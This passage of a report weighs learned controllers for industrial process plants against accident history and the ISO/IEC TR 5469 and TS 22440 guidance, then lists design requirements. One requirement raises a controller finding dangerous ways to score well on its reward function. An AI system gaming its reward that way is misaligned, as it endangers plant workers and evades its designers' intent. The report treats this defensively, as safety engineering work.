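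Even at three false alarms a day, staff would see about 86 false alarms for each true one if real faults occurred once a month. Human controllers at Marshall and Huntington Beach disbelieved correct alarms after seeing many harmless ones, and a learned detector could lead staff to do the same. The two studies also provide little evidence about start-ups, because Hartung and colleagues removed start-up and shutdown data before testing, and Blakely's record from the sodium loop contained none.

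### When adoption makes sense

The case for learned control is strongest for jobs like the one at Yokkaichi. ENEOS used it on a loop that operators had been adjusting nearly a hundred times a day, and left alone the loops that already worked. A controller that takes over such work saves energy and frees people to watch the rest of the plant. The extra time would have helped the board operator at Texas City, who was running three units alone.

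One argument against learned controllers, made by Meshkati, is that operators lose the skill to take over. Operators may also not know when to take over. During the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi, they telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because its valve movements were unfamiliar. They are now comfortable with it, and one member of staff put its reliability at "100%". Such confidence is useful but can be misplaced, as the Buncefield supervisors' confidence in their alarms was.

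The other main objection is that engineers cannot inspect a learned policy as they can an equation. This matters less if the plant's designers assume that the control system will fail, as HSE tells them to. A learned controller is then a reasonable choice for a loop where a separate trip can bring the plant to a safe state without the controller. It is a poor choice where the controller is the protection, or where a company uses it to justify removing a trip or an operator. Savings like those at ENEOS make such removals tempting.

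### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

The main international guidance on AI in safety systems is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). This technical report offers information and methods but doesn't set requirements. It covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that non-AI safety functions protect, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The ENEOS column is an example of the second use.

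ISO/IEC notes that established safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it. Those standards are written for engineers who start from a specification and check the product against it, but a learned system's behaviour depends largely on its data. If the training data leave out an important case, the model will be wrong there, and further training on common cases can make it worse at handling rare but critical ones. If the system keeps learning, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested, and their results become less reliable.

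This last point conflicts with the hotel system's design, in which the controller retrains every night. The nightly routine scores each new version on held-out data before installing it and keeps the old version available. These precautions are sensible for a hotel, but a few automatic scores are much weaker than the checks expected of a safety system.

The remedies in TR 5469 include a supervisory function that keeps the system within safe limits, a way to detect when to switch away from the AI, and redundancy that uses different methods. TR 5469 also discusses monitoring in service and learning from incidents.

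The successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists requirements for the same three uses in its entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, and says that companies should apply them alongside existing safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series. Part 3, which gives examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*.

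### Requirements drawn from the accidents

The accidents suggest some more specific requirements for a plant that wants to install a learned controller:

- Keep a separate, non-learned trip whose sensor is on the vessel or pipe that can cause the harm. In the Merrimack Valley, both regulators measured the wrong main.
- Check every level the controller acts on against the measured flows, and alarm on a mismatch. At Texas City this would have exposed the false reading within minutes.
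- Give the controller measured valve positions, and train it on cases where position and command differ. The light at Three Mile Island showed only the command.
- Return the controller to advisory mode after any change to pipes, instruments or software, until someone has tested it on the changed plant. At Taum Sauk, a misspelt name in an untested program change disconnected the emergency probes from a pump.
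- List the states in which the controller may act, and keep it out of start-ups unless it has passed tests for them. Bayer's crew fed waste into a cold vessel during a start-up.
- Switch to conventional control when anyone bypasses a trip that protects against the controller's mistakes. One offshore platform was producing with its whole safety system bypassed, and nobody on board knew.
- Have someone who did not write the reward function look for dangerous ways to score well. Nobody asked what the computer in HSE's batch reactor would do if a fault occurred just after the catalyst went in.
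- Test the off switch and the fallback regularly, with the operators who would use them. The emergency stop button on the screen at Buncefield had never been connected.

Most of these would also be good practice for a conventional controller, and a well-run plant may already meet several of them. The tests for start-ups and the search for flaws in the reward are the most specific to learned control, and probably the hardest to do well, because nobody can list every state a plant might enter. The separate trip therefore matters most, since it has to detect only one dangerous condition, whatever the controller did to cause it.
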